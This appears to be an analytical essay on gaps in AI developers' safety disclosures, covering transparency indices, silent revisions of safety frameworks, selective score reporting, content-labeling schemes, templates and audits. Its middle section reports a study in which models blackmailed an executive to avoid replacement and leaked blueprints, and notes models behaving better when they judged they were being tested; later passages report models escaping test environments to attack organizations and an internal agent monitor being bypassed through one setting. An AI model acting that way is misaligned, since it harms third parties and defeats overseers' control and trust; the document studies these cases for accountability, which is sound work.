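*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 items of information about their flagship models, from training data to usage policies. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) looked for public information about 30 agents, which are AI products that carry out tasks with little supervision, such as filling in forms or editing files. The table shows how many published each item.

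| Item | Published for |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 of 13 developers |
| A list of the risks considered | 9 of 13 developers |
| Names of outside organizations hired to test for risks | 5 of 13 developers |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 of 13 developers |
| Evidence that safeguards work | 3 of 13 developers |
| Risk tests that outsiders can repeat | 1 of 13 developers |
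| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 of 13 developers |
| Results of internal safety tests | 5 of 30 agents |
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 of 30 agents |
| Safety testing by a third party | 3 of 30 agents |

Developers scored an average of 40.69 out of 100 in Wan and colleagues' index. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average had been 58 the year before, but the researchers had since changed all but nine of the 100 items, made several stricter and added new companies. The drop is therefore not a reliable measure of growing secrecy.

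At least five developers listed the risks they had considered but reported no test results for them at release. Readers can spot this gap more easily than most because the list shows what a full set of results would cover. Few readers would think to look for overlap between training data and test questions, so they are less likely to notice when it goes unreported. Overlap also affects the results that developers do publish, because a model can score well on questions that were in its training data. No reader of these 13 developers' documents can tell how often that happened.

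Staufer and colleagues tried to fill in eight safety fields for each agent, or 240 in all. They found no public information for 135 of them (56%). Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus had information in one each.

Nearly all the agents run on a GPT, Claude or Gemini model, which usually has its own card. A customer may assume that the model's card covers the agent too, but an agent's behavior also depends on its tools, memory and permissions. Staufer and colleagues found no agent safety tests and no outside testing for Comet, a Perplexity browser that carries out tasks on websites, though Perplexity had published research on one kind of attack. In 2025, security researchers showed that Comet could treat malicious text on a web page as commands.

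Staufer and colleagues wrote "None" where they could confirm that something didn't exist and "None found" where they couldn't find it. They gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, and only four of the 30 entries received substantive comments. The remaining blanks are therefore slightly more suspicious than ordinary omissions, although companies often don't answer email, and one told Wan and colleagues that its team was too busy to prepare a report.

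Reuel and colleagues examined 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, and 248 later sources, most of them independent. They scored each from 0 to 3 on how much detail it gave about seven social impacts, including bias, privacy and environmental costs. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. This comparison favors the outside evaluations, because the researchers found them by searching for evaluations of these impacts. Still, an average of 0.77 means that a typical developer's report either ignored an impact or mentioned it vaguely. Only 8% of developers' reports covered the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content.

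Some of these blanks come from a lack of good methods, but others look like choices. Developers' reporting on environmental impact fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023, so at least some of them already knew how to report it. An employee of one company told Reuel and colleagues that companies "don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything". Another said that companies often run such evaluations only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or are required.

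Reviews of cards for less prominent models have found the same pattern. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) reports that almost all of the recommended cards it examined discuss bias and performance limits but lack a comprehensive assessment of risks.

### Silence about changed promises

System cards report test results. A separate document, usually called a safety framework, sets out which tests a developer promises to run and what the developer will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. Developers revise these frameworks, often with a changelog or a blog post describing the changes. A reader who trusts the changelog will assume that any promise it doesn't mention is unchanged.

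Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, tested that assumption by collecting every public version he could retrieve of 12 developers' frameworks. He traced 710 commitments across 12 revisions and checked whether the developer's own account identified each material change and its direction. For 64% of the material changes, it did not. Under a looser standard, which accepts a mention of the general type of commitment, 30% went unmentioned.

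About 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Developers left 70% of weakenings unannounced, compared with 52% of strengthenings. If the other 25% of changes were all strengthenings, weakenings made up about 80% of the unannounced changes and about 65% of the announced ones. Because weakenings were the majority in both groups, someone relying on the changelogs would mostly have underestimated how much had changed, and to a lesser extent what share of the changes were weakenings.

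Language models did much of the coding, and Zhu was the only person who coded the changes by hand, so another coder could get somewhat different percentages. Practices also differ widely between companies. Anthropic has published a marked-up copy showing every text change for each revision of its main framework since version 2.2. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

### Models released before their cards

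Companies sometimes release a model without a safety document. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. Google told TechCrunch that it had held the card back because the release was experimental, although the public could already use the model. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card and said it wouldn't publish one, because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, meaning one among the most capable AI models.

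Both explanations are plausible. A developer may well want to finish its tests before writing them up, and a model that can do nothing new may add little risk. But risk doesn't depend only on whether a model is at the frontier, and an early release exposes people to a model while they have no test results to consult. OpenAI normally published cards for its major models, so regular readers could notice that this one was missing, though a new customer probably couldn't.

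A missing result is more informative when the developer has said it reviewed the model. *EvalCards* (2025) reports that Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash in December 2024 with a blog post that mentioned a review by its Responsibility and Safety Committee but did not give the findings, describe the procedure or list the tests. Google had therefore ruled out the most innocent explanation for the missing findings, which is that no review took place. A sceptical reader should count their absence against the model, though a trusting reader may be reassured just because the post mentions a review.

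### The blackmail test

Outsiders rarely learn what a missing test result would have shown, but they did after May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Its system card described a simulation in which the model threatened to expose an engineer's affair to avoid being shut down. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, noted how much media attention this attracted. Fortune (2025) pointed out that the test became public through Anthropic's own card.

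In June 2025, Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic published *Agentic misalignment*, a comparison of 16 models from several developers. Each model played an assistant called Alex, which could read and send email at an invented company. The emails revealed that an executive named Kyle was having an affair and planned to replace Alex that afternoon. The researchers also ruled out the harmless ways to prevent this. For example, colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, and nobody could reach the rest of the board in time.

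In the main version, the researchers also gave the model a goal, such as serving American interests, that conflicted with the company's new direction. In a second version, the model faced replacement but had no such goal. In a third test, the model had a conflicting goal and an opportunity to leak military blueprints to a rival company, but no threat of replacement. The researchers ran each test 100 times per model.

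The table shows the results for one model from each of seven developers, alongside Wan and colleagues' score for how much each developer disclosed about risks. The score counts five items, including a list of risks and the results of risk tests.

| Model | Risk items disclosed | Blackmail, goal conflict and replacement | Blackmail, replacement only | Leaked blueprints, goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
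| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 3 of 5 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 1 of 5 | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | Not scored | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| Grok 3 Beta (xAI) | 0 of 5 | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 1 of 5 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 0 of 5 | 9% | 0% | 76% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 1 of 5 | 0% | 0% | 44% |

By Wan and colleagues' standard, Google, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta had reported no risk tests when they released these models. OpenAI had reported some for o3, its flagship at the time, but GPT-4.1 had no card. Nothing in the release documents for these six models suggested that four of them would resort to blackmail in around 80% of runs or more.

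A developer's silence was very weak evidence about its model. In the main test, two of the seven models (29%) stayed below 10%, as did two of the six (33%) whose developers had reported nothing comparable. Knowing that a developer had been silent would therefore have raised the probability that its model was one of the better ones by only four percentage points. There was an increase only because the one developer that had reported a comparable result had reported a bad one. With seven models, even that small difference could be due to chance.

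The other developers most likely reported no such result because they had never run such a test. Anthropic's researchers built the scenario by trying to provoke bad behavior from Claude, and nothing suggests that others had a similar unpublished result. In terms of Dye's model, hardly any of the developers that reported no result had evidence to disclose.

A bad result for one model is also evidence about models built in similar ways, though a reader of the May card could easily have concluded that Claude was the model to avoid. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that 10% or 90% of leading models would attempt blackmail in this situation. Any one model then has a 50% chance of doing so. Once Claude has done it, the 90% possibility becomes nine times as likely as the 10% one, and the chance that another given model would do the same rises to 82%. Anthropic's card should therefore have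 lowered this reader's trust in rival models with no published result nearly as much as in Claude.

The results also show how a single published test can make a model look safer than it is. If Alibaba or Meta had run and published only the blackmail tests, their models would have looked far better than the rest, but Qwen3-235B leaked the blueprints in 76% of runs and Llama 4 Maverick in 44%. GPT-4.1's blackmail rate fell from 80% to zero when the researchers removed the conflict of goals, but it leaked the blueprints in 99% of runs. Claude Opus 4 had the highest blackmail rate of the seven models and the third-lowest rate of leaking.

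Anthropic ran the comparison and had an obvious interest in showing that the problem wasn't unique to Claude. But the design may have worked against that interest. The researchers had repeatedly adjusted the prompts to bring out harmful behavior in two Claude models, so the scenarios were better suited to eliciting such behavior from Claude than from its competitors. They acknowledged that they hadn't searched for scenarios in which other models would do badly and Claude would not. They also released their code so that others could check the work.

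These rates can't predict how often a model would blackmail someone in real use. Anthropic knew of no such case, and the researchers had deliberately left the models few alternatives. No model attempted blackmail when there was neither a threat nor a conflict of goals. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it attempted blackmail in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was being tested. The figures in a card may therefore be too low if a model recognizes the test.

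Later models do better, at least on this kind of test. *From 8B to Frontier* reports tests of 22 models from nine developers on blackmail, espionage and a scenario in which the model could let somebody die. Five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic misbehaved in 0% to 1% of runs under every condition, while DeepSeek V3.2 took the lethal action 100% of the time. OpenAI and Anthropic may have fixed the underlying problem. They may also have trained their models on similar scenarios, which had been public for months by then. That training would help less with situations nobody has thought of. Anthropic (2026) published new simulations that summer, again including competitors' models.

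The disclosure helped outsiders test other companies' models and probably gave developers a reason to work on the problem. Anthropic got the bad publicity, but much of the benefit went to others. That might well make a company more reluctant to publish its next bad result.

### Publishing the best of several scores

A developer can also mislead by omission if it runs the same test several times and publishes only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025), cited by Wan and colleagues, examines this problem on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on people's votes on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. Some companies could enter several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4.

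Luck alone would raise the best of 27 scores. Suppose all the variants are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. If a developer tests one variant and publishes the score, that score will be right on average. The best of three will be about 8 points too high, the best of 10 about 15, and the best of 27 about 20. A rival with an equally good model and a single entry would therefore score about 20 points lower on average than the best of 27, even though every published score is a real test result.

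In practice, variants differ in quality, so trying several is a sensible way to find a good one, and only part of the winner's lead is luck. If true quality varies as much as the random error does, the best of 10 variants will score about 22 points above the average variant but be only about 11 points better. A developer can remove the luck by testing the winner again and publishing the second score.

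The same arithmetic applies to safety tests. If a model misbehaves 20% of the time, the rate measured in a 100-run test will typically vary by about 4 points. A developer that repeats the test 10 times and reports the lowest rate will report about 14%. If it instead tests 10 slightly different prompts and reports the lowest rate, the gap could be much larger, as GPT-4.1's drop from 80% to zero suggests.

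A reader who knew there had been 10 attempts could correct for this, but the developer leaves out the number of attempts. This kind of gap is harder to suspect than an untested risk, because the card has a figure where the reader expects one.

### Whether developers pay for disclosing

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 went well beyond simulated blackmail. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations.

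In October, the European Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information after judging that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January and lead to fines. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

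The AI Act may not apply, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute this reading.

On the available evidence, the Commission is not penalizing disclosure itself. It has fined nobody over these incidents, and its questions are about the breaches and the companies' safeguards. Hacking four outside organizations would be serious however the public learned of it. The companies also had less freedom to stay silent than Anthropic had with its blackmail test, because the attacked organizations might have discovered the breaches and made them public.

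Other developers could conclude that disclosure brings trouble. OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of what went wrong and received demands for more. A company with a similar incident that no outsider had noticed would have faced no questions about it. The expected penalty for staying silent depends on the chance of being caught and the size of the penalty for concealment. If a hidden incident has a 20% chance of coming to light, silence brings a lower penalty on average unless the penalty for concealment is more than five times the penalty after disclosure. That ratio isn't yet known in Europe because the Commission hasn't finished a case of either kind.

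Public reactions can have the same effect without a regulator. A customer who avoids Claude because of the blackmail result, and picks a model whose developer never ran the test, has rewarded the developer that knew less about its model. Media attention doesn't show that many customers did this. But the expectation that they will is enough to make developers test less, or at least publish less. Reuel and colleagues' interviews suggest that concern about reputation already shapes what companies report.

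### Reasons to withhold results

Some omissions protect the public. A card that listed the questions that got a model to help with a biological weapon would be useful to somebody who wanted to build one. A detailed account of how people got around a model's safeguards could help others do the same until the developer fixed the weakness. Publishing test questions also makes them less useful, because they may end up in the training data of later models.

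These are good reasons to leave out methods and examples, but much weaker reasons to hide that a test took place. A developer can report that it tested for help with biological weapons, who did the testing and whether the model crossed the developer's danger threshold, without printing any prompts. Similarly, eight of the 13 developers in Wan and colleagues' index disclosed enough about how they protect models from theft to receive credit for it, although companies worry that such disclosures would help thieves. Two of the eight, Anthropic and Google, had given security as a reason for withholding other information.

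Commercial secrecy is a more convincing reason for withholding some items than others. Companies regard their computing power as a competitive advantage, and details of training data could be used against them in copyright lawsuits. Wan and colleagues suggest that disclosing risks could also expose a company to claims from people its product has harmed. That explains why a company might not report a bad test result, but it gives others little reason to welcome the omission, since the people at risk would most want to know.

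Readers can draw conclusions from a withheld result even when the reason for withholding it is honest. If developers publish good results from biological weapons tests and cite security whenever the results are bad, readers will soon learn to treat "withheld for security reasons" as bad news. The phrase is uninformative only if the developer withholds these results whether they are good or bad, and readers believe that it does. A developer could make that believable by announcing what it will withhold before it runs the tests. It would then have to keep quiet about good results too, which is a disadvantage when a rival is advertising its own.

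## Ways to make a missing mark less misleading

Readers misinterpret a missing mark mostly because they misjudge c, the share of false items that carry a warning, or k, the share of genuine items that carry a mark in their favor. A platform can change these shares by marking more items, or it can help readers estimate the current shares more accurately. AI developers have similar choices about the gaps in their safety documents.

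### Tags on true stories too

Labeling true items as well as false ones raises k, the share of true items that carry a label. If k reaches c, the share of false items that carry one, a missing label should be no evidence either way. But in Pennycook and colleagues' second experiment, a missing label made people less willing to share even true headlines. On a platform, this would reduce sharing of accurate stories that nobody had checked yet.

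Tagging equal shares of the true and false stories also takes a lot of work when most stories are true. Suppose a platform carries 900 true stories and 100 false ones, and its fact-checkers have time to check 60. They pick the most suspicious, and half of those turn out to be false, so warnings cover 30% of the false stories. Tagging the other 30 as true takes almost no extra work, but it covers only 3% of the true stories. A missing tag then multiplies the odds that a story is true by 1.38, compared with 1.43 for warnings alone. To tag 30% of the true stories, the fact-checkers would have to check another 240 of them, four times their present workload, and hardly anyone doubts most of those.

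### Saying that nobody has checked

A "not checked" notice doesn't change either share, but it shows readers why a story has no tag. If the platform puts the notice on every unchecked story, a story with no notice and no warning must have passed a check.

The evidence on this is indirect. Some people in the same experiment thought fact-checkers had verified the unstamped headlines even after being told otherwise, but they read that instruction only once, so the result is weak evidence about how a notice beside each headline would work. In the example above, the notice would appear on 940 stories out of 1,000. People might stop noticing it, or they might take it for a mild warning and trust nearly everything a little less.

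For photographs, the equivalent is a notice that the origin is unknown. Young and colleagues would mostly keep this notice from the public for now, because nearly every file would get one until C2PA credentials spread. They think it may be worth showing "provenance cannot be asserted" in validation tools later, if people start to distrust files without credentials. Viewers would then need other evidence to judge a file, such as a video of human rights abuses from a place where nobody has a phone that signs files. They also couldn't tell from the notice whether a file had never been signed, or had been signed and then altered by someone else too heavily for the software to recognize.

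Google offers a much weaker version. It mentions on its Google Photos help page that credentials "aren't available for every photo or video", which helps only people who read that page.

A notice meant to explain a missing mark can itself mislead if it is badly worded. LeeYouk built a prototype feed that shows "No AI involvement detected" when neither the uploader nor an automatic detector reports any AI. In tests on 400 images, the detector missed 27% of fully generated pictures and 65% of pictures that someone had edited with AI, so most AI-edited pictures would get this label if their uploaders didn't disclose the edits. If half the pictures in a set had undisclosed AI edits, a picture with this label would have a 59% chance of being unedited. One person who tried the feed wrote of the detectors, "They seem pretty confident that it was not machine generated." Readers are less likely to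 mistake a notice for a finding about the picture if it describes the check, as in "not checked" or "checked with a tool that misses most edits".

### Publishing coverage

A platform could also tell people what share of false stories or AI images it marks. This changes only the coverage that readers assume.

Pennycook and colleagues told everyone in their second experiment that Snopes had checked 75% of the headlines, and still found an implied truth effect. Well-informed readers should trust unstamped headlines more when coverage is that high, so the result doesn't mean the explanation failed. A published figure should shrink the effect only if it is low. If fact-checkers catch 5% of false stories, a reader who gives a story a 50% chance of being true should raise that to only 51% when it has no mark. The experiment gave everyone the same high figure, so it can't show whether people would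 respond to a low one.

Coverage is hard to measure because someone has to find the fakes that the platform missed. Rijsbosch and colleagues identified 75 deepfakes among 500 posts. At that rate, reviewers would have to look through 6,000 posts to find the roughly 900 deepfakes needed to estimate a coverage of about 30% to within three percentage points. They would have to check more posts in an ordinary feed, since those 500 came from searches for risky topics and AI terms. The estimate would still leave out any fakes that fooled the reviewers.

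Susser and colleagues argue that watermarks are better suited to measuring how much synthetic content a platform holds than to judging single items, and compare this to testing wastewater for a disease. A platform could use watermarks in this way to count some of its synthetic uploads with less effort, then publish the share it labeled. But that share would leave out every image from a generator that adds no watermark, so it would overstate how often the platform labels deliberate fakes. Separate figures for political posts, or for posts less than a day old, would help readers more than one average, but they would also show hoaxers which kinds of posts are labeled least often.

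### Credentials on every photograph

Google gives the implied truth effect as a reason for how its phones handle credentials. In *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, Lynch and Hanna (2025) write that when only synthetic content has an "AI" label, people falsely believe that unlabeled content is not AI. (Researchers on AI images call this the implied authenticity effect; "implied truth effect" is the older name.) Google instead divides media into files with verifiable proof of how they were made and files without it.

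The Pixel 10's camera app attaches a credential to every JPEG photo it takes. Google Photos adds one to any JPEG edited with its AI tools. If the edit doesn't involve AI, the picture gets a new record only if it already had a credential. TechSpot's *Google is making AI images easier to create* reports that Google plans to extend credentials to video from the Pixel 8, 9 and 10.

This raises k, but phones from one maker can't raise it much. Suppose half the images in a feed are AI-generated and half of those carry a label. Without credentials on photographs, an unlabeled image has a 0.67 chance of being real. If 5% of real photographs carry credentials, an image with neither mark has a 0.66 chance. If 90% do, the chance falls to 0.17, which reverses the implied authenticity effect because an unmarked image is then probably AI-generated. Google's two categories could make people doubt unmarked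 photographs before credentials are common, since nearly all existing real photographs belong in the category without proof.

When a device adds credentials by default, people can learn something from a missing credential if they know that device took the picture. A JPEG from a Pixel 10's camera app that has no credential has lost it at some point, and an editor can ask how that happened.

Apple's system, by contrast, lets the photographer choose whether to sign. Apple (2026) introduced Reference Image with the iPhone 18 Pro, whose main camera can sign the data from its sensor. Gregory (2026) explains in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* that the photographer has to switch to a special mode before taking the picture. The phone then keeps the signed sensor data as a kind of digital negative, and the photographer can later choose to have Apple's servers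 "develop" it into a viewable image with Apple's signature. Because this requires two choices, most iPhone owners will have no Reference Image of most scenes, so a missing one is almost no evidence against a photograph. People who don't sign are therefore less likely to be suspected of faking a photograph, but viewers have less evidence for judging whether it is real.

Both companies have tried to reduce the harm to privacy. Each Pixel key signs a single image, so nobody can use the keys to link two pictures to the same phone, and Gregory notes that Reference Image doesn't rely on location. The Pixel also keeps its own secure clock, so it can add a trusted timestamp offline and the credential can remain valid after its certificate expires. However, Golaszewski and colleagues found that under C2PA's specifications someone can replace a timestamp without the checking software detecting the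 change. Such weaknesses matter more as more people come to expect a credential.

### Showing only results that are nearly certain

Young and colleagues recommend that companies consider showing the public only high-confidence results. They list 60 possible combinations of results from checking a file's credential, watermark and fingerprint. In the 20 that give high confidence, either the file has a valid credential that matches it, or its watermark leads to a stored credential that matches it exactly.

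Showing only the certain signals puts fewer marks on the wrong items, but it also lowers c and k in the formula. Someone who crops an AI-generated picture may leave the watermark readable, but the file no longer matches the stored record, so the public would see no label. Suppose a platform can find some signal in 60% of AI images, and people have altered half of those since they were generated. In a feed that is half AI, an unlabeled image has a 0.71 chance of being real if the platform shows every signal, and a 0.59 chance if it shows only the certain ones. Viewers ought to trust unlabeled images less under the cautious policy, but they have no way to see this on the screen.

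The benefit goes mainly to marked items, since wrongly labeling a war photographer's work as AI may do more harm than missing a fake. Young and colleagues would let forensic investigators see the weaker signals, so a journalist with access could learn much more than the public from an empty result.

### "Suspected" labels

A graded label, such as the "suspected" mark in China's rules, raises c because it moves some fakes out of the unlabeled group. But it also raises f, the share of genuine items that get a warning by mistake.

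LeeYouk's detector gives an idea of the exchange. It wrongly flagged 3% of the real pictures in the test of generated images and 6% of those in the test of edited ones. Suppose a feed has 900 real photographs and 100 AI images:

| | AI images are fully generated | AI images are edited photographs |
|---|---|---|
| AI images flagged | 73 | 35 |
| Real photographs flagged | 27 | 54 |
| Chance that a flagged picture is real | 27% | 61% |
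| Chance that an unflagged picture is real | 97% | 93% |

Before the flags, any picture had a 90% chance of being real. When the fakes are edited photographs, a viewer learns little from the flags about the rest of the feed, and most flags land on real pictures. A better detector would help, but the problem is hard to avoid when real photographs greatly outnumber fakes. The mistakes may also affect some groups more than others. LeeYouk cites a study in which AI-text detectors disproportionately flagged writing by non-native English speakers.

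Another risk is that if a platform labels pictures it merely suspects, people may conclude that unlabeled ones are above suspicion. A label meant to be tentative would then create an implied authenticity effect.

### Process histories

Some designers want to replace the yes-or-no label with a record of what people did to an image. In LeeYouk's prototype, creators state which AI techniques they used and why, and they can attach source pictures and prompts and mark the altered regions. Viewers can open this record or blur the marked parts.

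Fifteen creators and 15 viewers tried it in a study published in November 2026. Each creator uploaded three pictures about a conflict between the United States and Iran, using information from an imaginary reporter. Each viewer looked through nine posts. Most creators found the system easy to use, and 11 said the effort of crediting added credibility. The task took a median of 17 minutes, including waiting and pauses, and seven creators called it time-consuming.

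The records were often wrong, though nobody had a reason to lie. All 15 creators worked with the same picture of an airstrike, which was entirely AI-generated. Nine described it as a simulated scene, two as a visual enhancement, and one as audio cleanup. Six marked nearly the whole picture as AI-generated, three marked only part of it, and six marked nothing. When a record marks only part of a picture, the rest looks like photography, so a carelessly made record can produce an implied authenticity effect within a single image.

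Ten of the 15 viewers were at least once comfortable with how a creator had disclosed AI use but had little trust in the picture itself, which is sensible. Nobody saw the same posts with a plain AI label, so the study can't show whether the histories worked better. LeeYouk also warns that someone could admit to removing a small object from a picture while hiding that AI had generated all of it.

One feature directly relevant to unlabeled posts is that each creator's profile shows how many of their posts involve AI and how many of those they disclosed, giving a coverage figure for that person. Fourteen viewers said profile information influenced their trust. But the figure counts only AI use that the creator admitted or the detector caught, so a creator whose edits always escape the detector can have a perfect record.

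### Templates for safety documents

A system card has no fixed contents, so a reader may not notice that a test is missing. A template with a fixed list of risks would make the gap visible, and separate entries for "not tested" and "withheld" would make it even more useful.

In the earlier example, half of all models deceive their users, and the 40% of developers that test for this publish mostly good results. A model whose card doesn't mention deception then has a 44% chance of being free of it. With the template, a model marked "not tested" would have a 50% chance and one marked "withheld" a 25% chance. The template doesn't make developers publish more results, but it distinguishes those that withheld results from those that never tested.

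Developers would have reason to resist this. A developer with a bad result would prefer to write "not tested", and that entry proves little unless somebody can check it. A developer could also skip a test it expects to go badly and truthfully write "not tested".

The most detailed template so far, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), deals with a different kind of gap. It sets out 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. Among other things, a report should state which version of the model the developer tested, what safeguards were active, how many runs there were, what score would rule a dangerous capability in or out, and whether the developer chose that score before seeing the results. A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion.

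These requirements make it harder to pass off the best of several scores as a typical one, or to report only how a model behaves with its safeguards on. But STREAM grades only the tests that a report includes, so a developer could describe one test perfectly and leave out four others. STREAM also doesn't judge whether a test was any good, and McCaslin and colleagues say that nobody should use STREAM directly to decide whether a model is safe.

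STREAM lets a developer leave out sensitive details without losing points if the report confirms that an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, has seen them, and that party provides a statement about them. The reader still doesn't know the details, but knows that someone outside the company has seen them.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a project that compiles published test results, acknowledges that an accurate entry can pass its automatic template checks even if it omits more important information. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) suggests making a model's card agree with its license and acceptable-use rules, so that a developer would find it harder to maintain a selective account across all three.

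### Redactions and audits

SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, makes reporting compulsory on the grounds that voluntary reporting is uneven. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026) quotes the law's finding that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Readers can therefore tell that the missing information exists, which they couldn't from an ordinary omission.

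The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which is separate from its code on marking AI content, gives the public less information about what has been left out. Companies that follow its safety chapter send the AI Office a full report on each model and, where necessary, publish a summary without the sensitive parts. The AI Office can see what was removed, but people who read only the summary may not be able to tell that anything was.

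An outside auditor can also check what a company leaves unsaid, which the company can't do for its readers. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, propose giving independent evaluators much the same access as employees, so that they can compare a company's documents with its systems and with what its staff tell them. The company could redact sensitive information from the evaluators' report only on narrow grounds, and the evaluators would decide everything else. They would also say whether any redaction matters to their conclusions. If they say it doesn't, readers needn't worry about what was removed.

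Two trials show what evaluators can find with such access. In March 2026, one person from METR, which evaluates AI models, spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. The system monitored only traffic labeled as coming from Claude Code, and changing one setting was enough to get around it. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had hacked Hugging Face. They couldn't query the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

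Both trials were narrow, so readers could draw wrong conclusions about what they didn't cover. "Audited by METR" could suggest that the whole company passed, when METR had looked at only part of one system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that system cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms, with little about their methods. Readers should infer nothing about areas an audit didn't cover, but they can do that only if the auditor lists those areas.

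More audits are planned. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host embedded evaluators, and an Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies had also agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December under a voluntary accord with the White House. The deadline is only for hiring, so findings will probably come later.

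Audits take up staff time and expose trade secrets to outsiders. Charnock and colleagues also warn that employees may censor themselves or move sensitive conversations to channels that evaluators can't see.

### The proposals compared

| Proposal | What it changes | What a blank would then mean | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided labels | Raises k | Nobody checked the item | One experiment, on sharing | Less trust in unchecked true stories |
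| "Not checked" notice | Explains the missing tag | The item passed a check | Indirect | A notice on nearly everything |
| Published coverage | Assumed coverage | As much as the figure justifies | One experiment, with one high figure | Missed fakes are hard to count |
| Credentials by default | Raises k | On a known device, a lost credential | No direct test | Doubt about other people's photographs |
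| High-confidence results only | Cuts errors, lowers c and k | Very little | Analysis of possible attacks | Hides good evidence about altered files |
| "Suspected" labels | Raises c and f | Slightly more likely to be real | Tests of one detector | Flags on real photographs |
| Process histories | Detail about how AI was used | No AI use, or a creator who left it out | 15 creators and 15 viewers | Time, mistakes, selective honesty |
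| Safety templates | Separates "not tested" from "withheld" | An incomplete report | Arithmetic | False or convenient "not tested" entries |
| Redaction rules | Shows that something exists | Depends on whether the rule requires a notice | Legal texts | Vague reasons |
| Outside audits | Checks what a company left out | Nothing important, within the audit's scope | Two short trials | Access, staff time, narrow scope |

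### Rules that miss the worst cases

A law that makes developers publish bad results raises c, which makes silence more reassuring. The added reassurance is justified for developers the law covers, but it gives other developers too much credit.

Suppose 100 developers have one model each, 50 of the models are dangerous, and a law requires 80 of the developers to report a failed test. Of those 80, 35 have dangerous models, and all 35 report a failure. Of the 65 models with no reported failure, 50 are safe, so a reader who doesn't know which developers the law covers should give a developer that reported nothing a 77% chance of having a safe model. But only five of the 20 developers outside the law have safe models, so the chance for them is 25%. Extending the law to those five would raise its coverage from 80% to 85% of developers without exposing any dangerous models.

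Real rules have gaps of this kind. SB 53's fuller duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The six companies in the White House accord are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. DeepSeek, whose V3.2 model chose the lethal action every time in one set of tests, is not among them. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model meant only for internal use may get no outside testing, because plans for a public release usually prompt that testing.

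Where a rule can't cover every developer, a public list of those it does cover would at least let readers interpret a missing mark correctly. In the example, the 15 dangerous models outside the law would no longer seem more credible because of the companies it covers.
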